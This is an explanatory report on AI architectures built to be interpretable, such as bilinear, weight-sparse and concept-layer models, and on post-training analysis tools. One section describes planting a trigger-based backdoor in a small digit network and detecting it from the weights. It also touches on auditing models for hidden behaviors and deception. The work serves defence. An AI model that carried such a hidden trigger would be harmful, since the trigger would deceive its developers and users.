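The eigenvectors also revealed faults in the networks. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors gave large weights to pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. This is a sign of overfitting, or learning accidents of the training images. Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to construct faint patterns that made the network misread other digits as a 3. They constructed these patterns from the weights alone, without running the network or training anything.

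Pearce and colleagues also tried another researcher's puzzle, which was to find the hidden rule a network used to label digits "true" or "false". The network compared each image with a particular picture of a 1 and with that picture's negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training data, a hint and several methods to find this rule. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, and its main eigenvector showed the target picture directly. But replacing the network changed the puzzle. The rule also suits a bilinear layer unusually well, because a squared term responds equally to a pattern and its negative.

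### Eigenvectors in language models

A language model usually has no obvious output direction to choose, except at the last layer. Pearce and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders to find features in a layer's inputs and outputs, then connected those features through the layer's weights.

Their main example is a circuit for negation in a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters, which they trained on simple children's stories. When the text suggests that a word like "bad" is coming, but the current word is "not", the layer raises the probability of words like "good". This requires two conditions at once, which a bilinear layer can express as a product:

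x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Let x₁ be 1 if the current word is a negation and x₂ be 1 if the model predicts a negative word; otherwise each is 0. If only one of them is 1, the two squares cancel and the output is 0. If both are 1, the second square is 0 and the output is 1. The matrix for this product has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of the same size. The real circuit was similar, with two dominant eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66. Predictions from those two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual strength of the output feature.

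Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested many features in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors predicted the feature's strength with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where it was present. That is impressive for two eigenvectors out of hundreds, although a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variation unexplained.

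The result also depends on how well the autoencoder is trained. When Pearce and colleagues trained one for 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error barely changed. A feature could therefore look complicated because the autoencoder was poorly trained, even though the layer computes it simply. Because the analysis uses an autoencoder, it also depends on the autoencoder's training text as well as the model's weights.

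Eigenvectors can have several meanings too. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found that the most important eigenvector for raising the probability of "swim" in a one-layer model trained on stories responded both to phrases like "love to" and to putting on clothes, because "swim" is also the start of "swimsuit". A single feature can also be split among several eigenvectors, because eigenvectors must be at right angles to one another and real features need not be.

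Depth is a bigger obstacle. An analyst can trace an eigenvector back to the layer before, but each one leads to a new set of eigenvectors there. A network with width d and L layers therefore has dᴸ patterns in the first layer. With a width of 512 and six layers, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, even without attention. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg don't expect the full decomposition to work for large models unless someone improves it.

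### How much performance a bilinear layer costs

In Shazeer's 2020 experiment the bilinear layer trailed SwiGLU by 0.012 nats, and in the 2021 retest by 0.009. Pearce and colleagues made their own comparison in six-layer models trained on children's stories:

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

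The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data. The difference disappeared when both models trained for the same amount of time, because the bilinear layer ran faster. But Pearce and colleagues note that a better implementation of the gated layers could change the equal-time result. A large lab would have such an implementation, so the equal-data comparison is probably the better guide to how much training efficiency it would lose by using bilinear layers.

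They also converted an existing model. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters and SwiGLU layers, and its developers had trained it on 3 trillion tokens. The general form of the Swish function is

Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(βz)

SwiGLU uses the Swish function, x · sigmoid(βx), with β = 1. When β = 0, the sigmoid is always ½, so the function is linear and the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues lowered a model's β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained it for another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 nats higher than that of a copy that got the same extra training while β stayed at 1.

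That is more than the gain from ReLU to SwiGLU in Shazeer's test. But the gap was still shrinking when training stopped, and the conversion used about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training. As with removing LayerNorm, a lab could in principle deploy the standard model and study a converted copy, but it would have to show that findings about the copy apply to the original.

The largest test since then is an informal one by the researcher Logan Riggs, who trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each. Riggs reports in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026) that models with bilinear and SwiGLU layers needed about the same amount of training to reach a loss of 3.0. This is encouraging, but with so few runs the experiment could not have reliably detected a gap of 0.01 nats.

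Riggs also replaced the softmax in attention. In bilinear attention, a head computes two scores for each earlier token, from two sets of queries and keys, and multiplies them:

weight = (q₁ · k₁)(q₂ · k₂)

A model with this attention and bilinear feed-forward layers needed about 4% more data than the standard one. It also had about 10% more parameters, and Riggs did not account for softmax attention running much faster with existing software. Allowing for such problems, Riggs guesses that the true figure is between 15% worse and 10% better. The bilinear variants did much worse at a smaller size, close to GPT-2 Small. Riggs suspects this was because other people had tuned the training settings for a softmax model of that size.

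### Comparing whole models from their weights

If attention is replaced as well, so that every part of a model only adds and multiplies, the whole model is one large polynomial. Two models with the same polynomial behave identically on all inputs, even if their weights differ. For example, a layer with the single unit (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) has different weights from a layer with two units that compute x₁² and −x₂², but B is the same for both. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use this to define a similarity score that equals 1 only when one model's output is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's. They calculate it layer by layer, so they never have to write out the full polynomial.

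They tested the score on a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. They trained a small bilinear network to read house numbers, then continued training it after adding a black diamond to the corner of 10% of the images and labeling all of those images "9". The network learned to answer "9" for 96% of images with the diamond, and its accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal the change.

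To see how clearly each method separated versions of the network from before and after the attack, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within them:

| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| The polynomials | 0.24 |
| The part of the polynomials that determines "9" | 0.43 |
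| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Outputs on images with the diamond gave the clearest signal, but a developer could run that test only if it already knew the trigger. The polynomials revealed the change without any images and indicated which digit was under attack. However, the method needs a version of the model from before the attack for comparison, so it could help a developer that saves copies during training, but not someone who has only the finished model. The largest language model in the study had two attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

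### Why frontier labs still use SwiGLU

No known frontier model uses bilinear feed-forward layers, although an engineer could turn a SwiGLU layer into a bilinear one by deleting one function from the code. People outside the labs don't know whether any lab has tried bilinear layers at scale. The public evidence suggests several reasons why a lab would not use them.

The performance gap between bilinear layers and SwiGLU is small but not clearly zero. Every controlled test precise enough to detect a gap has favored SwiGLU, by 0.009 to 0.016 nats. If bilinear layers still needed 6% more data in a billion-dollar training run, switching to them would cost about $60 million. Riggs's result suggests that the gap could disappear in larger models, but no one has publicly reported training a bilinear model from scratch with even a few billion parameters.

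Whether bilinear layers train stably at that scale is also unknown. SwiGLU's largest products, which occur only when the gate's input is positive, can already destabilize training. A bilinear layer has no nonlinearity to suppress negative inputs, so it can produce large products whatever the signs of its two projections. DeepSeek clamps such values, but a clamp is also nonlinear, so analysis from the weights would stop being exact whenever a value reached the limit.

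The benefit to a lab is still modest. It could study individual feed-forward layers more precisely, but it would still need sparse autoencoders to find the features. If it kept softmax attention, it could not use the methods that treat the whole model as a polynomial. No one has yet used a bilinear layer to find a dangerous behavior in a large model that analysts of a SwiGLU model had missed. Such a result would give a lab a much better reason to accept the 6% penalty.

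Riggs estimated that only four or five researchers work on these models full time. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of the mathematics behind them, discusses only three substantive works on interpretability. Of the three, only the work on bilinear layers changes the model to make it easier to analyze.

Supporters of these designs do not assume that frontier labs will adopt them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that if such models cannot match standard performance, there will be "no incentive to adopt them at scale", though they would still be useful for research. Riggs doubts that any lab would deploy them as frontier models if they needed, say, 50% more compute, and hopes instead for smaller models that do one job. A company that makes self-driving cars, for instance, might accept a less capable model if it could verify how the model works.

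## Whole models built for analysis: sparse weights and named concepts

Switching to bilinear layers changes one part of a transformer and seems to require, at most, a few percent more training data. Two companies have tried bigger changes. OpenAI trained models in which nearly every weight is zero, so that people can trace a behavior from input to output. This design needs at least a hundred times as much compute as a standard model. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, which expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions from concepts, some of which have names. Guide Labs believes that this design adds very little overhead, but its experiments can't yet show this.

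### Training a model with few connections

In a standard feed-forward layer, each neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. If the stream has 2,048 coordinates, each neuron has 4,096 connections. An analyst who knew what a neuron stood for would still have thousands of connections to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) wanted each neuron to have only a handful. A model with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many neurons. SoLU had also discouraged this spreading, but by limiting how many neurons are active at once.

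The OpenAI team used a transformer similar to GPT-2, usually with eight layers, and trained it on Python code. Each training step has two parts:

1. The optimizer updates all the weights as usual, including those that are currently zero.
2. In every weight matrix, the program keeps the weights farthest from zero and sets the rest to zero.

A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if its update is large enough. The model starts with all its weights, and the nonzero share shrinks over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

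### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The search could keep or remove individual neurons, attention-head channels, and coordinates that a layer reads or writes. They froze each removed piece at its average value over the training data, so it carried no information about the current input. An optimizer chose which pieces to keep by minimizing the task loss plus a penalty for each piece kept. The finished circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15 nats, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

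Gao and colleagues ran the same search on a standard model that had about the same loss on ordinary code. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks. When they instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the model did depend on it. But the sparse model needed far more compute than the standard one to reach the same loss.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

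The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 pieces and 9 connections. Suppose the text so far is `print('hello`. The model works out the closing mark like this:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, a "quote detector" neuron is positive at an opening mark of either kind. A "quote type" neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value.
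3. The head's query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the token with the largest key, which is the opening mark.
4. The head copies the quote type from that token. A positive number raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative number raises the score of the single one.

Here is the calculation with simplified numbers and a query of 5:

| Token | Quote detector (key) | Quote type (value) | Attention weight |
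|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| `('` | 1 | −1 | 98.7% |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

The head's output is −0.99, so the model closes the string with a single quote. If the string had opened with a double quote, the output would have been +0.99.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few connections to check, Gao and colleagues think someone could understand the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

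Understanding another circuit let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets. But the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, while two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than one open bracket among 10. They predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Studying the sparse model also revealed something about ordinary ones, because standard models of similar ability made the same mistake.

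Even small behaviors took a lot of work. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The bracket circuit was already much messier than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and the team doubts that anyone could trace it without knowing the task.

### Can the search find circuits that the model doesn't use?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a standard model on two of three tasks, but only some of them did on the third.

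Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task. Given a sentence such as "when Rita went home," the circuit had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. No model would have learned this from stories, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 pieces that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", took about 10 pieces. The search has so many pieces to choose from that, by removing the right ones, it can produce behavior that the full model doesn't have.

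The search also found wrong explanations for real behavior. After "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the correct next word is "him", because the first name is male. Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences where the two people had opposite genders, and 77 runs found a circuit that was accurate enough. Many of those circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, probably because they used the second name and output the opposite pronoun. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it can't have worked that way.

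Drori attributes the problem to the search rather than the sparse training. Drori's version of the search also set removed pieces to zero instead of freezing them at their averages, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. The problem with the search weakens the 16-fold figure most, since that figure comes from the search alone. The quotation-mark and bracket circuits have stronger support because Gao and colleagues also tested their explanations by changing activations by hand, and correctly predicted from the bracket circuit how the full model would fail.

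### What single weights do

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the search by studying one weight at a time in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026). They set the weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote 100 short Python functions to describe those passages. For one weight, the best function checked whether the current word was "import" or "from".

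To test a function, they put the weight back only where the function was true. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while putting the weight back everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. They also rejected functions that were true at more than half of all positions, since a function that is nearly always true would pass without explaining anything. Finally, they tested the chosen function on text that the language model had not seen:

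| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample | Weights that passed reliably over ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's standard model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a standard model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models offer the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. A weight in the sparse model was about six times as likely to pass the stricter test as a weight in the other model.

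These percentages cover only nonzero weights in feed-forward layers, and even in the best model 85% of them failed the stricter test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation, but they reach that majority by counting the zero weights, which do nothing and so need no explanation. The true share of understandable weights could be higher than they measured, since their functions check nearby words and can't express something like "this phrase refers to a person". But even a function that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

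### Why zeros are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as a standard model of the same ability. Even at the low end, matching a model that cost $10 million to train would cost $1 billion.

GPUs can't easily skip multiplications by zero, because they do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second in those units and only about 60 trillion in all its others. If the nonzero weights are scattered around a matrix, the fast units spend nearly all their time multiplying by zero.

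The slower units can skip the zeros, and Gao and colleagues found them faster for a single multiplication once fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. But each training step has to compute an update for every weight to decide which ones should survive, and the optimizer keeps running averages for all of them. The matrices also start out full and become sparse only gradually. The team therefore didn't use the faster programs in training. A chip designed for sparse models would help, but it would need extra wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, which would leave less room for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models can never be as efficient as standard ones.

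They expect efficiency to improve, partly because many neurons in their models end up doing nothing, which wastes compute. But even a tenfold improvement would leave a sparse model needing 10 to 100 times as much compute as a standard one.

When the team widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its loss fell and its circuits got smaller. However, widening a model this way means updating more zeros. The team also had trouble keeping models analyzable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, which is a bad sign for a design that would have to compete with models trained on trillions of tokens.

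Gao and colleagues write that sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". In an online comment, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the expense a "terrible cost" and describes the need to train a special model as a downside the team accepts to get clean circuits. The team hopes instead to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3 and look in them for mechanisms that frontier models might share. It has also begun linking sparse models to standard ones through learned "bridges".

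### Steerling's layer of concepts

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs described in August 2026, has ordinary dense weights. Its main addition is a concept layer between the last transformer block and the final matrix that produces the token scores. The layer splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 known concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". The vector u is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model finds by itself and that have no names. The remainder, ε, is whatever the concepts leave out. Because the final matrix is linear, the score for a token y splits the same way:

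score(y) = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

where kᵢ is how strongly known concept i is present, Kᵢ is its direction, uⱼ and Uⱼ are the same for unnamed concept j, and W_y is the final matrix's row for y. Suppose a concept called "European capitals" is present at strength 0.9 and would add 5 to the score of "Paris" at full strength. It then contributes 4.5. If the other named concepts contribute −0.2, the unnamed ones 1.5 and the remainder 0.7, the score is 6.5. Removing "European capitals" from the sum would lower the score by exactly 4.5.

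This sum is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasize, because Guide Labs defines ε as whatever makes it exact. One could split any model's final vector this way, even with meaningless concepts. The important questions are how much of the score the concepts supply and whether their names are right.

Guide Labs trains the model to rely on the concepts. Extra loss terms reward it for detecting the concepts present in a passage and for leaving little in the remainder. Training also drops the remainder at random, so the model can't depend on it. After the second stage of training, concepts supplied 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. That figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, and an analyst still has to work out what each unnamed concept means.

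Removing ε would have raised the figure to 100%. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model but decided to keep ε because the model lost too much capability without it. This suggests that forcing the whole prediction through a fixed set of concepts makes a model less capable, and that Steerling avoids some of that loss by leaving part of the prediction unexplained.

The layer also explains only the last step. It can show that "European capitals" raised the score of "Paris", but not how the earlier blocks determined that the concept applied. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable, and they warn that a concept can carry information its name doesn't mention, such as a "sports" concept that also encodes gender.

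If the model uses its concepts, strengthening one should make it write about that subject. In a late checkpoint from the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts that Guide Labs tested never became active, however much it strengthened them. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to strengthened concepts. The final score was 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how well the text expresses the concept with how well it reads. Describing the concept in the prompt instead had scored 1.16 with the earlier checkpoint.

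### What the labels cost

To train the concept layer, Guide Labs needed to know which concepts each passage contained, and no suitable set of labels existed. It made one in three steps:

1. A language model with 24 billion parameters wrote short tags for 44 million passages.
2. Guide Labs grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, threw out incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. It also wrote short lists of labels for tone and a few other categories.
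3. It trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to recognize the resulting concepts and ran it over the whole training collection, about 11 billion passages and 1.5 trillion tokens.

Running the small model over the collection takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, at two operations per weight per token. That is 2.4% of the 7.6 × 10²² operations that Guide Labs used to train Steerling. Tagging the original passages adds at least another half a percent. Labeling takes the same amount of compute whatever the size of the model that learns from the labels. For a model ten times the size of Steerling trained on the same text, the total would therefore be about 0.3% of training compute, which a large lab could easily afford.

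Their quality is more of a concern. Guide Labs showed people the words most closely associated with each of 100 concepts and asked whether the words formed a recognizable idea. They clearly did in 55% of responses and looked incoherent in 17%. In a second test, people gave the machine-written names an average rating of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. So the names are probably about as good as people could supply, but some of the groups of words don't seem to share a clear idea.

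Of the 33,732 concept labels, about 33,600 describe the content of text, and science is the largest subject. Only 8 cover categories relevant to alignment, so a developer who wanted to watch for deception would probably need to add more labels of that kind and train the model on them.

### Does the penalty stay fixed?

To test their claim that the cost doesn't grow with scale, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of model with and without the concept layer. One kind predicts the next token in the usual way. The other is a diffusion model, like Steerling, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and works on blocks of 64 at a time. They trained four to six sizes of each at four levels of compute, estimated the lowest loss at each level, and fitted a curve in which loss falls in proportion to C⁻ᵅ. A separate fit estimated the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited parameters and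 data:

| Model | α | Estimated floor in nats (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, standard | 0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token, with concepts | 0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion, standard | 0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | 0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The models with the concept layer have a higher α than the standard models, so on these curves the percentage by which the layer raises the loss shrinks as compute grows, and eventually the layer lowers the loss. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the ratio of their loss to the standard models' would fall by about 7% for next-token models and 12% for diffusion models.

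Madsen and colleagues don't believe the models with concepts improve this much faster. They used the same list of concepts at every size, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling. The smallest models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. Without this bias, α might be equal with and without the layer, or lower with it, in which case the penalty would grow. Four levels of compute are too few to tell. For the diffusion model with concepts, the floor could be almost anywhere between 0.14 and 2.47 nats.

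A lab would first want to know how much higher the loss is at equal compute. When Madsen and colleagues discuss their results, they compare the exponents and the floors but don't give that number.

They also used the small models to predict Steerling's loss. They predicted 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72. The error of 0.11 nats is much smaller than the 0.47 from a simpler fit, but it is more than twice SwiGLU's gain over ReLU in Shazeer's test. On the diffusion models' curves, a loss 4% higher than expected is equivalent to training with about half the compute. Some of the error may come from the data, since Steerling was trained on a broader mixture of text than the small models were. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't show how much the concept layer raises the loss. Measuring that would require a second model of the same size, trained the same way without the layer.

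### Steerling against other models

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, each of which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute:

| Model | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The six averaged 57.8, so Steerling was about 11% behind. LLaDA, the most similar because it is also a diffusion model, was 10 points ahead. The gap widened after Guide Labs trained Steerling to follow instructions. Steerling then averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4 average of five similar models. None of these comparison models was close to the frontier by August 2026.

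The scores don't show how much of the gap comes from the concept layer, because Steerling also used less compute and Guide Labs made mistakes in training it. The company found that it had hidden too many tokens late in the first stage and included too little math and code. The second stage corrected both mistakes and raised the MMLU score by 17 points and the grade-school math score by 30.

### Other designs

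The Dual-Stream Transformer splits the residual stream in two. Attention layers write to one part and feed-forward layers to the other, so an analyst can tell which kind of layer supplied a piece of information. The design can also restrict how attention heads mix their outputs. In tests with 29 million parameters, keeping the heads fully separate raised the loss by 8%, and allowing only limited mixing raised it by 2.5%. If NVIDIA's scaling curve applied to such a small model, offsetting those increases would take about 4 times and 1.6 times as much compute, respectively.

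Prototype models compare an input with typical cases learned in training, so people can look up similar examples. Madsen and colleagues mention a recent one, PRISM, which traces outputs to training data through a layer of learned prototypes. Steerling does something similar with a separate search index.

Of the models built for analysis, those that use mixtures of experts may have the best commercial prospects, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and other leading developers already use mixtures of experts to save compute. The extra neurons also make features less likely to share a neuron. Monet has 262,144 tiny experts in each layer. It forms them by pairing each of 512 half-experts with each of another 512, so it doesn't have to store every expert separately. Its developers removed much of a model's knowledge of a subject by switching off the experts associated with that subject. MoE-X uses ReLU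 inside its experts and sends tokens to the experts that will have the fewest active neurons. Its developers tested it on chess and on ordinary text, and it predicted the text slightly better than GPT-2 did.

| Design | Largest test | Cost compared with a standard model | What people could analyze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | A few complete circuits, and 10–15% of the nonzero weights tested |
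| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Unknown at equal compute; labels add about 3% | How much each concept contributes to the final scores |
| Dual-Stream Transformer | 29 million parameters | 2.5% to 8% higher loss | Which kind of layer supplied information |
| Monet | 4.1 billion parameters | Similar benchmark scores | Which experts hold knowledge of a subject |
| MoE-X | Small models, comparable to GPT-2 | Similar performance | What individual neurons respond to |

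The designs that seem to lose little efficiency explain much less than OpenAI's. Steerling explains the last step of a prediction, and Monet shows where some knowledge is stored, but neither lets anyone follow a computation from start to finish as the quotation-mark circuit does. Gao and colleagues would like to combine the approaches by building mixtures of experts with sparse weights. A chip can skip a whole expert much more easily than scattered zeros, so this might recover some of the efficiency lost to sparse weights.

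## Analyzing a standard model after training

A lab can avoid the drawbacks of a special design by training whatever model performs best and studying it afterwards. By 2026 Anthropic was using this kind of analysis to audit Claude models before release. It can reveal things a model represents internally but doesn't write, which may be enough for some kinds of monitoring. It doesn't yet fully explain how any large model works.

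### Rewriting activations as features

The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few feature directions. It first computes the strength of every feature on its list:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

It then multiplies each direction dᵢ by its strength fᵢ and adds the results to the constant vector b, which gives the reconstruction x̂.

Training adjusts W, b, c and the feature directions dᵢ to minimize

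‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, so most strengths end up at zero. In one public set of autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each autoencoder has 32,768 features for a vector of 4,096 numbers, or eight features per number.

The reconstruction is often incomplete. In the example of three features that share two neurons, dot products gave A and B only half their true strengths when both were present, so an autoencoder with such a simple encoder would reconstruct only half of the true vector. Analysts call the missing half the error term and can't interpret it.

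Autoencoders may also split a single concept among several features, or let a specific feature take over some of the cases that a general one should cover. Anthropic still called autoencoders valuable in *Circuits Updates – June 2026*, which describes a new variant.

### From features to computation

Features describe what a model represents at one point, but not how it got there. A transcoder addresses this by imitating a whole feed-forward layer. It reads the layer's input and predicts the layer's output as a sum of a few features:

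FeedForward(h) ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Analysts can then replace the feed-forward layers with transcoders and draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features caused which others on a particular prompt. They fix the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values on that prompt, which makes the connections between features linear. If a "Texas" feature has strength 2, and its direction has a dot product of 1.5 with the input direction of a later "Austin" feature, it contributes 3 to that feature. In 2025 Anthropic used such graphs to show a Claude model working out a state from a city and then naming the state's capital. Its researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

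Gao and colleagues, who built OpenAI's weight-sparse models, point out that the graphs don't fully explain why a head attended to the tokens it did, because analysts hold the attention weights fixed. They add that the connections between features are too noisy to describe the model in general, so analysts have to draw a new graph for each prompt. Later work explains some attention patterns, but many heads usually contribute, and the explanation is rarely simple.

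### Neurons may be clearer than they looked

Analysts adopted these tools because they thought individual neurons were too hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that belief on Llama 3.1 8B, which has SwiGLU layers. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They scored each neuron's effect on the choice, kept the highest-scoring neurons and froze the rest at their average values.

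Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons, out of about 459,000 at each token, were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. When they froze only those neurons, almost none of the preference remained. A circuit made of autoencoder features was no smaller than the circuit of neurons.

Earlier comparisons had favored autoencoders partly because researchers studied the feed-forward layer's output, after the last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits made from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from that output. Neurons also have no error term, and analysts don't have to train anything to use them. But subject–verb agreement is a simple task, so we can't infer much from the number of neurons it needs about how many are involved in something like deception.

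Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire audited neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and found that about 90% seemed to have one main function, while only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026). Cammarata thinks older architectures are partly why earlier researchers found neurons messy. If so, labs made neurons easier to interpret while trying to improve performance, and the case for redesigning feed-forward layers is weaker. The 90% isn't comparable with the 35% of neurons that raters could interpret in the SoLU study's standard models, because the criteria differ.

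As part of a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how useful neurons are for safety tasks (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). In open-weight models, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behavior, and they also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

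### Bridges and weight decomposition

OpenAI's bridges are a way to use an analyzable model to explain a standard one. Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse model alongside an already trained standard model with the same number of layers. Before every attention and feed-forward layer, a bridge translates activations in both directions between the two models. They train the system to translate accurately and to match the standard model's predictions when a computation starts in one model and crosses a bridge into the other.

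To test this, they found a channel in a four-layer sparse model that distinguished single from double quotation marks. They gave both models a string that opened with a double mark, set the channel as if the mark were single, and sent the change across the bridge. The standard model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

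These successes are modest and come from a small model. Sparse models need so much compute that Gao and colleagues don't expect to explain a whole frontier model this way. They suggest training the sparse partner only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusals. A lab could then keep its standard architecture and train an analyzable model just for the behaviors it worries about.

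Weight decomposition works on the model's matrices instead of its activations. The aim is to write each matrix as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input. For example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole matrix, row 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Whole matrix, row 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **First piece, row 1** | 2 | 2 |
| **First piece, row 2** | 2 | 2 |
| **Second piece, row 1** | 1 | −1 |
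| **Second piece, row 2** | −1 | 1 |

The two pieces add up to the whole matrix. For the input (1, 1), the second piece gives zero, so the output comes entirely from the first. For (1, −1), the output comes entirely from the second. Every weight in the matrix is nonzero, yet each of these inputs uses only one piece. Because the pieces add up to the original weights, this method need not leave an unexplained remainder, though the pieces may still be hard to understand. The first papers on this approach, from 2025, used toy models.

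### Anthropic's Jacobian lens

The most informative results on production models come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

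This derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ changes the final vector at the same token or a later one. Averaging it over many positions in 1,000 prompts gives one matrix, J, per layer. Multiplying an activation by J and then by the model's usual output matrix gives a score for every word in the vocabulary.

The researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The prompt didn't contain the word "spider", but the lens showed it partway through Claude's layers. When the researchers measured how much of "spider" and "ant" the activation contained and swapped the two amounts, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

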